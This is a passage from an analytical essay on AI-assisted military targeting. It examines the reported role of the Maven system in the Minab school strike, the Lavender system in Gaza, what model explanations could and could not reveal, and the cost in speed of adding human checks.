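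About a third of the time, then, at least one explanation is wrong, and the analyst doesn't know which. This estimate assumes that the four explainers fail independently. If they all fail on the same cases, all four explanations are faithful 90% of the time. If their failures never coincide, that drops to 60%. To reach 90% with independent failures, each explanation would have to be faithful 97.4% of the time.

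Even four faithful explanations might not be enough, because each model treats the previous model's output as fact. The phrase translated as "launching soon" might refer to a fishing boat. The risk model's explanation could correctly report that the message raised Christo's score, and the analyst would still have no reason to doubt the translation. To check the translation, someone has to trace the claim back to the original message and find a person who speaks the dialect, but in the story the duty translator is unavailable.

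### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles from a US airstrike killed 157 people there, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175.

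The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released its findings by 26 November. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March whether AI had played a role. So the United States has published no official finding about what Maven did.

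The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and had been inside its perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* found that the attack also struck a clinic and other buildings, in a pattern that suggested a precision strike on the neighbouring military complex. If so, the missiles probably hit their intended targets, and the mistake was in choosing the school as one of them.

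Most accounts of how that happened come from anonymous officials:

- The main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Some analysts had noticed the walls, separate entrances and playground, but the database didn't include what they had found, as Chennamkulath (2026) relates in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.
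- Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. These details also come from Bloomberg, as summarised by EconoTimes.
- Officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to three people who spoke to CNN and whom The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites.

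In an earlier account, from March, Albergotti blames people instead of AI. Former officials and others familiar with the campaign say in it that the site had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have revealed the school. Reviewers who noticed something odd could also have asked for software to compare the images, but it isn't clear that anyone did.

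The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do. Both trace the error to a record that people had failed to update. Albergotti describes what AI could have caught, while Bloomberg reports that Maven recommended the site. Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing the site, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*.

Even if Bloomberg's account is right, Maven may have worked as its designers intended when it recommended the site because the database listed it as military. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. That is also consistent with Bloomberg's account, but it doesn't show how much the person relied on Maven.

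### What an explanation of the model could have revealed

If the press reports are right, most of the failures at Minab were outside the model.

| Reported failure | What an explanation of the model could show | What would have helped more |
|---|---|---|
| The database listed the school as a Guard facility | That the recommendation depended on this entry | The entry's source, and the date of the last check |
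| The database lacked what some analysts had seen | Nothing, if the software had no access to their findings | A link between analysts' notes and the database |
| Officials ignored warnings about old intelligence | Nothing | A rule against striking until someone rechecks old entries |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | Whether Maven had any evidence besides the entry | Practice on cases where Maven is wrong |
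| Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site | Nothing | An assessment by the specialists |

An ordinary attribution might have made matters worse. It could have shown faithfully that the site ranked highly because the database listed it as a Guard facility and because it was next to a naval base. Most reviewers would have found those reasons convincing, even though the model's information was years out of date.

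An explanation of the model could have helped most in the fourth row. A reviewer who sees a site in the database and then sees Maven recommend it may count these as two pieces of evidence. Suppose the database lists 1,000 sites and ten of the entries are out of date. If the software checks every entry against new images and catches nine of the ten, one outdated target remains. If it only repeats the entries, all ten remain, although the recommendations might look the same on the screen. A tester could distinguish the two cases by deleting a site's entry and running the software again. If the site disappears from the recommendations, the software had no independent evidence strong enough to support it.

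In these accounts, no neural network misread an image, so Minab is weak evidence that commanders need to see inside neural networks. It is much stronger evidence that they need to see the source and age of their information. The Pentagon's findings could change this assessment if they describe a software fault that officials haven't mentioned to reporters.

### Israeli systems in Gaza

According to RUSI, Israel builds "banks" of targets before a conflict, with AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. Regular updates should make an error like the one at Minab less likely, provided the updates are correct.

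The Lavender system reportedly ranked people in Gaza as possible targets. It is harder to see whether a person is a fighter than whether a building with a wall, a playground and a website is a school. If a score is based on phone contacts and changes of address, the model may draw the wrong conclusion from accurate, recent data, so an explanation of the model could be more useful here than at Minab. An analyst who learned that a man's score depended mainly on moving house three times could see how little that proved, since families in a war zone often have to move. But the analyst would need enough time to think and permission to reject the recommendation.

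### Remedies and their cost in speed

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process. But Maven can't correct the underlying databases, so an analyst who spots a mistake still has to get someone to fix the entry, or the mistake may reappear in the next list.

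Some of these ideas are older than the war. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that a 2022 Pentagon strategy called for real-time maps of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended that programme in 2025. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

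The other side argues that every check takes time and a slower military may lose. The Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy aims for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Waiting 20 minutes for a second opinion could give a missile launcher time to fire. Summers accepts that Western militaries can't oversee operations in their current way at machine speed. He wants allied governments to redesign that oversight, agree now on which judgments people must make, and use AI to improve the checks.

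Whether there is time for checking depends heavily on the target. Displaying the source and date of a database entry takes no extra time once the software stores them. Rechecking old entries takes longer, but planners can do it before a war. If 200 of 1,000 entries were old and each recheck took half an hour, the work would take 100 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 13 analysts. That is little time compared with the decades the military spent compiling the list. For a moving truck, the same half-hour might mean losing the target, so a short warning that all the evidence comes from one source may be the most that reviewers can use.

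It is also unclear how much the speed of the strikes achieved. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the pace and scale of strikes with military victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November. Surprise arguably mattered most on the first day, which is a good reason to strike quickly that day but not to skip checks in the weeks before.

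Checking results after a strike doesn't slow the decision to attack. Lewis considers the biggest risk to be that nobody checks the answer afterwards, since a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school at Minab had been struck. Within a month, the number of targets struck had grown from 1,000 to 13,000. If investigators had quickly traced the first day's error to an old database entry, planners could have rechecked similar entries before attacking the remaining targets.
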